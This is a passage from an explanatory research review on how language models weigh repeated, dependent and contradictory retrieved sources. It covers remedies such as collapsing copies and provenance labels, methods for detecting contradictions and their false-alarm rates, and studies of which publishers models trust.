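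Opus and Sol reasoned before answering, while Haiku and Luna had reasoning switched off, so the difference may come from reasoning as much as from the models. Naphade found that step-by-step reasoning hardly changed older models' answers, but asked for the reasoning only after the models had answered.

These results show that two of the late-2026 models can discount dependent reports when given the degree of dependence. Retrieved passages don't come with that number, so the test can't show whether Opus or Sol would detect that three newspapers had reprinted one agency story.

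### Instructions and provenance labels

Telling a model to ignore repetition is the easiest remedy, but it isn't reliable. Schuster and colleagues told their models to assess each source's credibility and not to let simple repetition influence the choice. This weakened the effect, but only the largest Llama model, with 70 billion parameters, returned to the preferences it had shown without repetition.

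Following a strict rule can also make a model less accurate. Shao and colleagues told models to use only the earliest report from each source. When a source's reports were actually independent, Opus and Sol followed the rule in all 744 cases and discarded useful evidence, which raised their average squared error from almost zero to 0.044. Under the same rule, Haiku improved when the reports were pure copies and got worse when they were independent. Opus and Sol stayed almost exactly right when given a milder note that warned against both overcounting and undercounting.

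Provenance labels give the model information about sources without instructions on how to weigh them. Metales and colleagues replaced their note with a table listing each report's outlet and original source. With three copies, Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 49% of the false claims and Llama 3.2 accepted 42%, both lower than with the note. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted only 1%, while the table had no effect on phi4.

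A note saying that three differently worded reports were rewrites of one story cut Gemini 2.5 Pro's acceptance from 100% to 36%, though nothing in the prompt let the model check this. If a system wrongly labels three real investigations as copies, a model like this could reject a well-supported claim. A false note saying that copied reports were independent didn't clearly raise acceptance in any model.

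### Collapsing copies and training models

The alternative is to combine the copies before the model reads them. Wang and colleagues compared this with other remedies in a search task. An agent could take up to six steps through a graph before giving a verdict. Repeated paths made all four of their untrained models spend more of their steps on studies they had already seen. The researchers then tested remedies on Qwen3-4B:

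| Remedy | Correct verdicts | Steps spent on repeated evidence | Studies found |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43% | 41% | 90% |
| Provenance labels | 43% | 42% | 88% |
| Labels and an instruction to count sources | 42% | 42% | 87% |
| Collapsing repeated paths beforehand | 83% | 0% | 96% |
| Training the agent | 87% | 4% | 80% |

Collapsing the paths almost doubled accuracy without any training. It also worked in the test where the model gave only a probability, cutting the effect of repeated paths from 7.5 points to almost nothing while the model continued to respond to separate studies. Training rewarded the agent for correct verdicts and for finding new studies, and penalised it for repeated visits. The trained agent stopped earlier and missed more evidence. Repeated paths still raised its confidence by 7.4 points, so the training changed how it searched more than how it weighed what it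 found.

The results were less encouraging on 188 real scientific claims. The trained Qwen3-4B was about 4 points less accurate than the untrained model with provenance labels, and collapsing the paths made the untrained model about 17 points less accurate. GPT-5-mini was 85% accurate with labels and 88% accurate with collapsed paths, too small a difference to be sure of. These results show that removing repetition can make a small model worse at using the remaining evidence. They don't test how a model weighs several sources, because each case contained only one document.

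Collapsing also requires the system to identify which passages come from the same original source. Wang and colleagues' graphs contained that information, but a system that reads web pages needs a copy detector, which can make the errors described earlier. Collapsing is still the most promising remedy for models such as phi4, which ignored both the note and the provenance table but accepted far fewer copied lies after filtering.

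Schuster and colleagues instead trained a model to give the same answer with and without copies. They kept one version of Gemma 3 4B unchanged as a teacher and trained a second version, the student, to minimise

loss = 0.2 × *D*(teacher without copies, student without copies) + 0.8 × *D*(teacher without copies, student with copies)

where *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. The first term keeps the student's original preferences between sources. The second penalises it for changing its answer when one of the tables appears twice.

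The researchers trained the model on conflicts between newspapers and individual people, then tested it on conflicts involving government offices and social media users. The training, combined with a prompt about credibility, cut the effect of repetition from 33 points to 7. In conflicts between a government office and an unnamed source, it cut the effect from 46 points to 10, and the model kept 72.5% of its original preference for the government office. Training took less than an hour on one graphics card.

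But the method has an important weakness: every repeated table in training was an exact copy that added no evidence, so the student was never trained on a case where a second table should count. After training, the effect of two users with a table each was closer to that of two names above a single table. If those users had each checked the date of birth independently, the model would be giving real confirmation too little weight.

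## When do two sources contradict each other, and can software tell?

Repetition can do more harm when sources conflict, so a system needs to detect whether they do. Two claims contradict each other if they are about the same thing, time and scope and cannot both be true. For example, "The Hartwell fire killed 47 people" contradicts "The Hartwell fire killed exactly 30 people." At least one of them must be false, but the contradiction doesn't show which, and both would be false if the fire had killed 49.

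Contradiction is also symmetric, meaning that if one claim rules out another, the second rules out the first. In principle, a system therefore needs to test each pair for contradiction only once, whereas it must test for entailment in each direction.

### Apparent conflicts

Many claims that seem to contradict each other fail one of the conditions in the definition. Accurate reports about Hartwell could produce all of these pairs:

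| What differs | One claim | Another claim | How both can be true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | Crews have found 30 bodies. | Crews have found 47 bodies. | The first describes Monday evening and the second Wednesday. |
| Scope | The fire killed 47 people. | The fire killed 41 people. | The second counts only employees. |
| Unit | The fire destroyed an area of 5,000. | The fire destroyed an area of 53,800. | The first is in square metres and the second in square feet. |
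| Definition | The fire killed 47 people. | The fire killed 52 people. | The second includes people who died of burns in the following month. |
| Entity | The Hartwell fire killed 47 people. | The Hartwell fire killed 12 people. | The second is about another fire in the same town. |

The system may have dropped the detail that explains the difference when it extracted the claims, or the detail may be in a part of the page that the search didn't return. For example, when Cattan and colleagues searched Google for "When did Toyota first come?", the short previews gave 1933, 1937, 1955 and other years. The full articles showed that the years belonged to different events, such as the founding of different company divisions and the release of the first cars. The researchers therefore gave their models a longer extract from each page, of up to 512 tokens.

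The Toyota question is also ambiguous because it could refer to more than one event. A good answer would list the main dates and explain what happened on each.

Two sources can differ in detail without contradicting each other. One page says the Titanic set sail on Wednesday 10 April 1912, and another says April 1912. If the first is true, so is the second. A third page says the ship anchored at Queenstown on 11 April, but that is a different event and doesn't tell us when the ship set sail.

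### Five kinds of disagreement

In June 2025, Cattan and colleagues released the 458 queries mentioned earlier, with about nine search results for each, as a benchmark called CONFLICTS. Experts sorted the queries into five categories, each of which needs a different response.

| Category | Example | Response it calls for | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| No conflict | When did the Titanic set sail? | Answer directly, without suggesting doubt. | 161 |
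| Complementary information | What does "CI" mean in policing? (Confidential informant or circle inspector) | Combine the answers, without presenting them as a debate. | 115 |
| Conflicting opinions or findings | Is fasting good for people with diabetes? | Report the disagreement and summarise each side neutrally. | 115 |
| Outdated information | How many countries have recognised same-sex marriage? (35, 37 or 38) | Give the latest answer, and mention older ones if useful. | 62 |
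| Misinformation | When did season 5 of *Prison Break* come out? | Ignore the wrong source and answer from reliable ones. | 5 |

To tell complementary answers from conflicting ones, the annotators asked whether one person could reasonably agree with all of them. Both meanings of "CI" pass this test. The fasting example is less clear because the disagreement could partly be a difference in scope. One source calls fasting an effective treatment for type 2 diabetes, while another advises people with diabetes against it without naming a type.

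The annotators flagged 297 of the 458 queries (65%) as conflicting. Of these, 115 had complementary answers, which can all be true, and the other 182 (40% of all queries) had incompatible answers. Outdated information caused 62 of the incompatible cases, and many of the older pages were presumably correct when written. The claims "35 countries" and "38 countries" no longer contradict each other once each is dated, but the system still has to determine which is current.

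Cattan and colleagues picked the queries from datasets known for changing, ambiguous or disputed answers, so these percentages don't measure how often ordinary searches return conflicts. They found only five cases of misinformation, and suggest that search engines rank unreliable pages lower. Five cases are too few to measure how well models handle misinformation. The *Prison Break* case also looks like an ordinary mix-up, because the wrong page gives the last episode's date as the season's release date.

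### Can models recognise the kind of disagreement?

Cattan and colleagues gave five models the category definitions and asked them to classify each query. Accuracy ranged from 53.1% for Qwen 2.5 72B to 65.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Always answering "no conflict" would have scored 35%.

In *Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?*, Khatri, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on 406 of the queries in October 2026. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 61.3% this time, and the newer Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 70.0%. Letting the models think for longer didn't improve either score.

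They also tested 11 decision models, which return a probability for each of several fixed options instead of writing text. These scored between 50.0% and 67.0% and cost at most $0.41 per thousand queries, compared with $3.65 for Gemini 3.8 Flash. They then sent Gemini the quarter of queries on which each decision model was least confident. For eight of the 11, the combination had no statistically clear disadvantage compared with Gemini alone, and it cost 25% to 37% as much.

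At least one of these models had trouble deciding whether answers were compatible. When Khatri and colleagues replaced the single choice with five yes-or-no questions, accuracy fell for every decision model. One question was whether all the answers could be correct. The model Jev 1.13 answered yes almost as readily for disputed topics as for complementary answers, and then labelled 89 of the 102 disputed queries as complementary.

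Removing the publication dates had no measurable effect on accuracy. The models seem to recognise outdated pages by their wording, such as "former" or "as of", and by conflicting values. They might therefore miss an old page if it gives its figures in the present tense and only its date shows its age.

CONFLICTS contains little misinformation, so Khatri and colleagues added some by taking 96 queries with no conflict and changing one search result for each to give a plausible wrong answer. Gemini 3.8 Flash labelled 52.1% of these altered cases as misinformation and 28.1% as "no conflict". With the original search results, it labelled 25.0% of the same queries as having some kind of conflict, although the experts had found none.

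Cattan and colleagues tested whether identifying the category improves a model's answer. With an ordinary prompt, the models gave the kind of response the category called for in 59.4% to 68.3% of cases. Telling them the correct category raised this rate by about 24 percentage points on average, while having them predict the category first raised it by 9. Answers on disputed topics improved most. With the ordinary prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash with thinking handled only 36.2% of these topics appropriately, often giving one side or strongly favouring it. When it predicted the category first, it handled 73.3% appropriately. On queries with no conflict, however, its score fell from 78.4% to 74.7%.

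Khatri and colleagues found a smaller and less certain benefit. When Gemini 2.5 Flash both wrote and judged the answers, 87.9% were appropriate without a category, 91.6% with a predicted category and 95.3% with the correct one. When Gemini 3.8 Flash judged the same answers, correct categories still helped but predicted ones did not. Better predictions would therefore be useful, but it is uncertain how much the current ones help.

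### How common are contradictions?

*Open Domain Question Answering with Conflicting Contexts* reports that up to 25% of unambiguous questions can lead to conflicting Google results. Conflicts were so rare in the company records used for *EnterpriseRAG* (2026) that the researchers had to add artificial ones.

The share of questions with conflicting search results can be much higher than the share of passage pairs that conflict. Ten search results make 45 pairs. If a quarter of questions had one conflicting pair among their ten results and the rest had none, only about 0.6% of all pairs would conflict.

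Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models*, estimated how often a fact in the English Wikipedia is contradicted elsewhere in the encyclopaedia. They checked 700 random facts using CLAIRE, a language model with a search tool. It flagged 44 facts, and people confirmed 23 of them, which gives a rate of about 3.3%, with a margin of error of 1.7 points. The true rate may be higher because CLAIRE can miss contradictions.

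Semnani and colleagues also collected 331 inconsistent facts from prominent articles. Of these inconsistencies, 54.7% were numerical, and 42% of the numerical ones differed by exactly one, often in a year. Others differed by more. For example, a French nobleman born in 1492 received a title in 1515, but a Wikipedia table says the title was created in 1492. Such errors are hard to find automatically. On the collected facts, the best system ranked an inconsistent fact above a consistent one 75.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

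### Checking claims in pairs

The standard way to find contradictions is to run an entailment classifier on pairs of claims. A set of *n* claims has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so 30 claims make 435 pairs and 100 make 4,950. Merging repeated claims first reduces the number of pairs and avoids reporting the same contradiction more than once. If three passages gave exactly 30 deaths and two gave 47, a system that hadn't merged them would report six contradictions for one disagreement.

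Most pairs of claims are unrelated. Comparing the number of deaths with the year the factory opened, for instance, wastes effort and gives the classifier a chance to make a mistake. Systems therefore select pairs before checking them. Guan's CAMS checks pairs of claims that have similar embeddings or share a name or number.

Selecting pairs of claims that share a number is a poor way to find numerical conflicts, because claims that conflict over a figure give different figures. This rule would select "30 killed" and "30 injured", which are compatible, but not "47 killed" and "49 killed". The shared name "Hartwell" would get the last pair selected if the extractor had kept it in both claims. Selection can also miss contradictions between claims that use different words. "The exits were locked" and "Workers walked out through the back door" share no name or number, and their embeddings may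 not be close enough for the pair to be selected.

Another way to save money is to check every pair of passages with a small classifier and send only the uncertain pairs to a language model, as *ConflictRAG* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) does. Its classifier is a neural network that estimates whether two passages conflict, using their embeddings (each passage is embedded together with the question) and the differences and products of those embeddings. If the network's confidence is below 0.7, GPT-4o mini classifies the pair instead. The network classified 73% of pairs without GPT-4o mini.

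| Method | Accuracy | Time | Cost for 5,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network only | 89.2% | 0.12 seconds | $0 |
| Small network, then language model if uncertain | 90.8% | 0.85 seconds | $12.80 |
| Language model only | 95.1% | 2.34 seconds | $34.00 |

The combination cost 62% less than using the language model for everything, but it lost most of that model's advantage and was only 1.6 points more accurate than the free network. The network probably assigned high confidence to many of its wrong answers, so those pairs never reached the language model.

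GPT-4o inserted the conflicts in this test, which may make them easier to find than natural ones. The detector's F1 score fell from 88.7% to 83.4% on naturally ambiguous questions.

*ConflictScore* checks each claim in a finished answer against every source document instead of comparing claims with each other. It reports a conflict if at least one document supports the claim and another contradicts it. With 20 claims and ten documents, that takes 200 checks. This approach gives the checking model the context around each statement, but it misses disagreements that the answer doesn't mention.

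In a test on 2,293 claims with Gemini 3.5 Flash, this method found 90% of the conflicts, and 98% of the conflicts it flagged were real. The researchers examined 50 cases where the model's label for a document differed from the reference label. In 28 of them, the reference label was wrong or out of date. Another 11 involved documents that contradicted themselves, such as an article that first says cats may read human emotions and later says there is no evidence that they can. Mistaken inferences caused 6 errors, and confusion between entities caused 5.

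### Why most alarms can be false

Those results come from tests in which conflicts were common. In the *ConflictScore* test, 56% of claims had conflicting evidence. The method wrongly flagged 2.3% of the other claims, and 98% of its flags were correct. Semnani and colleagues estimate that only 3.3% of claims in Wikipedia have conflicting evidence. If conflicts were that rare and the method's error rates stayed the same, about 58% of its flags would be correct.

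The problem is much worse for pairs of claims. Suppose the passages on a topic yield 80 claims, which make 80 × 79 / 2 = 3,160 pairs, and five of those pairs really conflict. A classifier that finds 90% of conflicts and wrongly flags 2% of other pairs will produce, on average:

- 5 × 0.90 = 4.5 correct alarms
- 3,155 × 0.02 = 63.1 false alarms

Only 4.5 of the 67.6 alarms, or about 7%, are real. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.14%.

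Selecting pairs helps because it removes pairs that could only produce false alarms. If a system narrows the 3,160 pairs to 200, the numbers change like this:

| Pairs checked | Real conflicts among them | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,160 | 5 | 4.5 | 63.1 | 7% |
| 200 | 5 | 4.5 | 3.9 | 54% |
| 200 | 4 | 3.6 | 3.9 | 48% |

In the last row, the selection step discarded one real conflict, so the system finds 3.6 of the original five on average. That may still be a good trade. However, the calculation is somewhat optimistic because it keeps the false-alarm rate at 2%. The texts within each selected pair are more alike, so the classifier may well make more mistakes on them.

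A second check on the flagged pairs can remove more false alarms. If it had the same error rates as the first check and its mistakes were independent of the first's, it would leave 4.1 correct alarms and 1.3 false ones from the full 3,160 pairs. But a missing date or shared name may well lead both models to the same error, so the real improvement would probably be smaller.

The share of a detector's alarms that are correct depends on how common conflicts are among the pairs it checks. When ConflictRAG's detector was tested, 92.1% of its alarms were correct. Its published scores imply that about 42% of the tested pairs conflicted and that it wrongly flagged about 5% of the pairs that didn't. If one pair in 100 conflicted and the detector's error rates stayed the same, about 14% of its alarms would be correct.

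False alarms can make the final answer worse, because a system that wrongly detects a conflict between its sources may present a settled fact as disputed. Models already do this without a detector. Cattan and colleagues examined inappropriate answers from Gemini 2.5 Flash and found that the model often expressed uncertainty or gave several possible answers when the sources did not conflict.

### One prompt over all passages

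A system can also put all the passages in one prompt and ask a language model whether they conflict. *From Evidence to Judgment* (2025) does this in the same prompt that produces the answer. Its prompt has the model assess each document, name the type of conflict and give a reason, plan a response, and then write it. This method takes one model call however many pairs of passages there are, and the model can use the full text to check dates and definitions.

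Gokul, Tenneti and Nakkiran (2025), in *Contradiction Detection in RAG Systems*, tested how well models detect contradictions. They had Claude 3 Sonnet insert contradictions into 63% of 1,867 document sets and left the rest unchanged. The models had to say, either directly or after reasoning step by step, whether each set contained conflicting information.

| Model | Prompt | Contradictory sets found | Alarms that were correct |
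|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | Direct | 30% | 90% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | Step by step | 57% | 95% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Direct | 54% | 92% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Step by step | 20% | 99% |

The models raised few false alarms but missed many contradictions, whereas a classifier checking thousands of pairs does the opposite. Step-by-step reasoning helped Claude but made Llama miss more contradictions. Contradictions between two documents were the easiest to detect, and the best model found 89% of them. No model found more than 46% of the contradictions within a single document.

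These models date from 2024, and newer ones may do better. Some of the test examples were also doubtful. In one type, a third document was supposed to make two compatible documents incompatible, but two expert annotators agreed that there was a contradiction in only 17 of 40 such cases. Gokul and colleagues take this as a sign that the contradictions were subtle. However, one of their published examples contains two identical descriptions of a painter and a third document saying that the painter is devoted to a single pursuit. Those documents don't contradict each other, so the models may have been right in some of the cases counted as misses.

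A model that notices a conflict may still fail to identify which claims conflict. He, Kirschbaum and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets*, gave models about 30 claims at a time and asked for the largest group that could all be true. On claims based on small edits to Wikipedia, Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept 62% of the claims it should have kept, and almost everything it kept was correct. Claude Opus 4.6 kept 57%, and about a third of what it kept should have been removed. On a second dataset with simpler conflicts, Opus kept 98%, so difficulty depends heavily on the kind of conflict.

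### Claims that conflict only together

Even a perfect check of every pair can miss a contradiction. Suppose three passages about the Hartwell fire make these claims:

- The fire killed 47 people.
- The fire killed 44 employees.
- Everyone who died was an employee.

Any two of these can be true together. For example, the first and second are compatible if three of the dead were visitors. But the three cannot all be true, because the first and third together imply that 47 employees died.

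A set of claims can be contradictory even when every pair in it is consistent. *Introducing Verification Task of Set Consistency with Set-Consistency Energy Networks* (Song, Son and Lee, 2025) gives an example with three claims: a train arrives at either 8 or 9 in the morning, it does not arrive at 8, and it does not arrive at 9. He et al. construct ever larger sets of this kind and prove that there is no limit to their size. Checking every group of three as well as every pair doesn't solve the problem, because 80 claims make 82,160 groups of three, and a contradiction can require four or more claims.

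Song and colleagues had GPT-4o check sets of statements for contradictions, either one pair at a time or all at once. They measured performance with an F1 score that weights consistent and inconsistent sets equally. On sets where some contradictions appeared only when all the statements were considered together, pairwise checking scored 0.49 and whole-set checking scored 0.71. On sets where two statements always contradicted each other directly, the scores were 0.57 and 0.93. Pairwise checking did badly even there because one false alarm was enough to label a set inconsistent. With a false-alarm rate of 2% per pair and independent errors, a consistent set with 45 pairs has a 60% chance of at least one false alarm.

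QXR, a method developed by He and colleagues, looks for the claims responsible for a conflict. A language model first judges whether the full set of claims is consistent. If it isn't, the software divides the set and asks the model about the parts until it finds a group that conflicts but becomes consistent if any one claim is removed. Sometimes each half is consistent alone but conflicts with the other, so the software keeps one half in the prompt while it narrows down the other. Once it has found a conflicting group, it removes a claim from it and checks the remaining set again.

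With QXR, Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept 96% of the valid claims in the test based on Wikipedia edits, up from 62%, and Opus 4.6 kept 97%, up from 57%. Each contradiction in that test involved only two claims, so the result doesn't show how well QXR finds contradictions among three or more. QXR also takes many more calls than a single prompt.

QXR is designed for consistency, but He and colleagues warn that a consistent set of claims may not be true. If the sources report "47 killed" and "exactly 30 killed", removing either claim resolves the contradiction, and QXR treats both removals as equally good.

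## Which sources do language models believe when left to decide?

When two passages contradict each other, a model that answers in a single generation has to choose one claim, report both or decline to answer. If it has no rule or publisher ratings to follow, it relies on what it learned in training about which text to believe.

### Relevance and signs of credibility

An early study found that the features people look for in a trustworthy text had little effect on which text models believed. Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, had GPT-4 write contentious yes-or-no questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer, and collected web pages on both sides. A model then read one paragraph supporting "yes" and one supporting "no", and answered the question. A paragraph's win rate is the share of its pairings in which the model gave the answer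 the paragraph supported. The study paired each paragraph with at least five opposing ones and showed each pair in both orders.

The five models, all from 2023, were Llama 2 Chat, Vicuna, WizardLM, GPT-4 and Claude Instant. For all except GPT-4, paragraphs won much more often if their embeddings were close to the question's. The researchers also had a language model edit the paragraphs. Adding scientific references or rewriting the text in a neutral tone made little difference or lowered the win rate. Adding an opening line that said the text was about the question raised the win rate substantially, although the line contained no evidence.

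Wan and colleagues did not give the models each page's address, date or headings. The models had to judge each paragraph without information about its publisher, unless the paragraph mentioned it.

### A ranking of source types

Schuster and colleagues tested the effect of the publisher directly, using the pairs of tables described earlier. The 7,440 pairs covered 373 invented subjects, and the two values in each pair were equally plausible. The sources were also invented, so the models couldn't rely on the reputation of a real newspaper or agency. Each pair appeared in both orders.

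The researchers measured how much the model's answer changed when they named the sources:

preference = *P*(A, with sources named) − *P*(A, without sources)

Here *P*(A) is the probability the model gives to the value in table A when it has to choose between the two tables. Suppose this probability is 55% when neither table has a source, and rises to 75% when table A is attributed to a government office and table B to a social media user. The preference for the government office is then 20 percentage points. Subtracting the original 55% removes any preference for the value itself.

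All 13 models preferred a table with a source to one marked "No source available". Government offices ranked highest across the models, followed by newspapers, with private individuals and social media users at the bottom. Eleven of the 13 preferred both kinds of institution to both kinds of individual.

The ranking shows the order of the preferences but not their size. Gemma 3 4B preferred a government office to no source by 29.6 points, but to a social media user by only 3.4. Repeating the lower-ranked source's table overturned the ranking, as described earlier.

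All the models also tended to follow newspapers with a larger circulation and social media users with more followers. A person's age, gender or academic title had only weak effects, as did whether a newspaper was local.

These results are compatible with those of Wan and colleagues because the two experiments varied different things. Wan and colleagues changed a text's wording and relevance without giving its source, while Schuster and colleagues changed the source and kept the format and relevance the same. A model could follow the more relevant of two anonymous paragraphs and also follow a government office's table when it contradicts an equally relevant one. Neither experiment shows what happens when a highly relevant blog post contradicts a less relevant official report.

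### Stated preferences and declining to answer

Asking a model which sources it trusts does not reliably predict its choices. Schuster and colleagues asked 13 models directly which of two sources was more credible, without giving them any conflicting tables. Across 15 comparisons per model, the stated preference was in the same direction as the actual one but stronger in 139 of 195 cases, and in the opposite direction in 38. For example, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.1 70B favoured younger people's tables but rated older people as more credible. Wan and colleagues also found little correlation between a paragraph's win rate and a model's rating of how convincing the paragraph was.

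The models also rarely abstained when given the option. When two equally plausible values have no source, the right response is that the evidence can't settle the question. Schuster and colleagues added this as a third option, and seven of the 13 models gave it a probability below 4%. Only Qwen2.5 32B gave it more than half, at 59%. Naming the sources gives a model some reason to choose, yet it made only three of the models less likely to abstain. Eleven models still ranked the four source types in the same order as before.

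The models had to answer immediately, without reasoning step by step. Newer models that reason first might abstain more often.

### How prior knowledge combines with outside evidence

On real questions, unlike those about invented subjects, a model often favours an answer before it sees any evidence. In September 2026, Kawada and Kellis proposed a formula for how outside evidence changes that view:

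final odds = (prior odds)^*w* × push

The odds compare one answer with another. The prior odds come from the model's probabilities before it sees the evidence, and the push measures how strongly the evidence favours the answer it suggests. The weight *w* sets how much the prior odds count. Under Bayes' rule, *w* is 1 and the push is the likelihood ratio described earlier. If *w* is below 1, the model gives the prior odds too little weight.

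Kawada and Kellis use the sum 4 × 28 + 15, which equals 127, and a faulty calculator that reports 137. Suppose the model initially considers 137 one-sixteenth as likely as 127, and that the report multiplies the odds by 8. Now suppose the calculator had instead reported 138, which the model considers only 1/256 as likely as 127. The results would be:

| Reported answer | Prior odds compared with 127 | Final odds if *w* = 1 | Final odds if *w* = 0.5 |
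|---|---|---|---|
| 137 | 1 to 16 | 1 to 2 | 2 to 1 |
| 138 | 1 to 256 | 1 to 32 | 1 to 2 |

With a weight of 1, the model keeps the correct answer in both cases. A weight of 0.5 replaces 1/16 with its square root, 1/4, and multiplying by 8 gives odds of 2 to 1 in favour of 137. The same factor of 8 isn't enough for 138, which started with a lower probability.

To estimate the weight, the researchers showed each model several wrong answers to the same problem and compared the odds before and after. On arithmetic, the weights for nine models ranged from 0.20 to 0.65. In other subjects, including word problems, logic puzzles and physics, they ranged from 0.13 to 0.69. The formula is approximate because it assumes that the push affects only the suggested answer, when in practice some of it also reached other answers.

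The apparent source of the suggestion also mattered. All nine models gave less weight to their prior odds and adopted more wrong answers when the suggestion came as tool output than when it came from a user. Even within a user's message, "my calculator showed" was more persuasive than "I believe the answer is", with a median difference of about 18 percentage points, although the models could not check whether anyone had used a calculator.

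### Adopting answers the model has rejected

A model that can recognise a wrong answer may still adopt it. Kawada and Kellis tested this with logic puzzles in which variables must be set to true or false so that every condition holds. Solutions to these puzzles can be hard to find but are easy to check. In one trial, a model judged whether a proposed solution was valid. In a separate trial, it had to solve the puzzle after a user or tool suggested the same solution.

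When twelve models were not allowed to work through the check, they adopted 93% to 100% of the wrong solutions they had rejected when allowed to do so. Qwen3-32B went from rejecting every wrong solution to adopting every one. The rate varied more on physics and molecular biology problems, from 42% to 99% where the checks were informative.

Because the trials were separate, the models could not see their own verdicts when they answered. Many probably never ran the check. On the science problems, ten of the 12 models wrote a median of at most 33 tokens of working, of the 4,096 allowed. Gemma 4 31B often wrote more, and the more it wrote, the fewer wrong answers it adopted (21% in the longest third of its responses, compared with 45% in the shortest).

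A lack of checking may not be the whole explanation. In a Llama model, the researchers found an internal signal that distinguished valid from invalid suggestions, but changing it had almost no effect on the answer. Changing the corresponding signal in a Gemma model did affect the answer.

### From suggested answers to retrieved passages

These results only partly carry over to RAG. Kawada and Kellis gave their models a bare answer to a problem that the models could, in principle, solve or check. A retrieved passage usually gives an explanation, a date or a publisher, and it often concerns something the model can't work out by reasoning, such as how many people died at Hartwell. A model is therefore often right to adopt a passage's answer, though it is never right to adopt an invalid solution to a logic puzzle.

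The formula's general form may still apply to passages, but the measured weights probably don't, since they already differed between users and tools. The effect of order may differ too. Kawada and Kellis found that later suggestions had more influence, while *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* reported that models favoured earlier evidence.

Passages can override a model's prior knowledge. In *The Attribution Blind Spot*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) gave models a passage that contradicted an answer they had given without it. On one dataset, Llama 3.1 8B followed the passage 94% of the time and Qwen2.5 7B 93%. On another, Llama followed it only 64% of the time.

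On that second dataset, Yu and colleagues also gave Llama evidence for both answers at once. It then returned to its original answer for 65% of the questions, gave the competing answer for 7%, and gave neither for the rest. This test used only 113 questions and one model, but it suggests that prior knowledge can act as a tiebreaker when sources disagree. In the formula, the opposing evidence would cancel out, leaving only the prior odds.

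### Preferences among real publishers

Models also have prior knowledge about publishers. Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, gave 12 models texts with the same meaning but different publishers' names, and asked which news story met higher journalistic standards or which research paper was better. The larger models had strong preferences and mostly agreed with each other, while the smallest had weak preferences.

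Some of these preferences were sensible. Models picked the paper labelled *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time when the topic was health and medicine, but only 19% of the time when it was computer vision. The models had apparently learned which field each journal covers, as well as how famous it is.

The models' use of other information was less consistent. Some models preferred news sources with more followers, while others preferred those with fewer. Models also responded differently when given a source's age than when given its founding year, although both convey the same information. GPT-4.1 Nano chose Associated Press Fact Check 80% of the time when given the full name, but 53% when given the account name @apfactcheck.

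Khan and colleagues gave models real news articles on 3,855 events, with a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning article for each event. Most of the larger models favoured left-leaning and centrist outlets. Swapping the outlets' names changed which articles the models chose, even though the text stayed the same. Telling the models not to favour any outlet made little difference.

Dai, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Media Source Matters More Than Content*, found a similar pattern in citations. For each of 1,340 questions, they gave a model one left-leaning and one right-leaning article about the same event and asked for an answer with citations. They measured the balance as

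citation index = 100 × (*L* − *R*) / (*L* + *R*)

where *L* and *R* are the numbers of citations to each side. The index ranged from 5.0 for Qwen2.5 7B to 10.6 for Qwen2.5 14B, with GPT-4o at 9.2. An index of 10.6 means that about 55 of every 100 citations go to the left-leaning article, so the imbalance was consistent but modest.

Removing the outlets' names reduced the imbalance, and swapping them almost reversed it. GPT-4o correctly identified an article's political leaning 64% of the time from its text and 99.8% of the time from the outlet's name alone. Instructions to avoid bias made the imbalance worse in nearly all cases.

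The experiment shows that the outlets' names influence citations, but not why. The outlets may differ in reputation for accuracy as well as politics, and a model could be responding to either. The political ratings also reflect American views.

### When the source outweighs the content

A model's preference for certain sources does limited harm when the texts are equally good, but it is a more serious problem when it leads the model to choose a worse option. Song, Park and colleagues tested whether this happens in *Source Preference in the Wild* (October 2026), using 12 models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.7 Flash. The models searched the web for products, hotels and research papers that met a list of requirements. The researchers rotated the order of the results to compare items in the same position.

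Every model preferred some websites to others, even when the items on them met the same requirements. The researchers then looked at pairs in which one item met one fewer requirement than the other and the model chose only one. The table gives the median share of cases in which the model chose the worse item.

| Website of the worse item | Website of the better item | Worse item chosen |
|---|---|---|
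| Preferred | Avoided | 68% |
| Neutral | Neutral | 19% |
| Avoided | Preferred | 2% |

The website's name probably explains only part of this gap. When the researchers swapped the names between two equally good items, every model chose an item more often under the preferred name. But hiding the names and addresses only weakened the preferences, so other differences between the items must have mattered too.

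Such a preference can start as a reasonable generalisation. Song and colleagues trained three small models to choose the better of two products from invented shops. One shop had the better product in 80% of the training examples. Afterwards, the models chose that shop's product 70% to 75% of the time, even when both products were equally good. The models developed no preference when the two shops had the better product equally often in training.

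An agent that searches for papers has to choose which ones to read. A preference of this kind could therefore remove one side of a disagreement before the agent compares any claims, even though choosing a hotel is different from deciding which of two claims is true.

### Is a preference for institutions a virtue?

In the experiment by Schuster and colleagues, preferring institutions seems reasonable. The models had no other basis for choosing, and a civil registry is more likely than an anonymous social media user to have someone's birth record. The researchers consider trust in institutions generally good. Dai and colleagues similarly argue against hiding outlets' names, because the names help a model distinguish established journalism from unverified pages.

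However, institutions can be wrong, and they can have a reason to mislead. Schuster and colleagues point out that lobbyists can capture them, and that an official account can drown out marginalised people who know more about what happened. Suppose a safety agency had approved the exits at Hartwell a month before the fire. If it now says they were open and a survivor says they were locked, the survivor may be the more reliable source, because the survivor was there and the agency has a reputation to protect.

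A ranking by source type also does not account for expertise. In a 1951 experiment that Schuster and colleagues cite, American participants found the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer more credible on atomic submarines than the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. A model that always ranked newspapers above individuals would wrongly favor *Pravda*.

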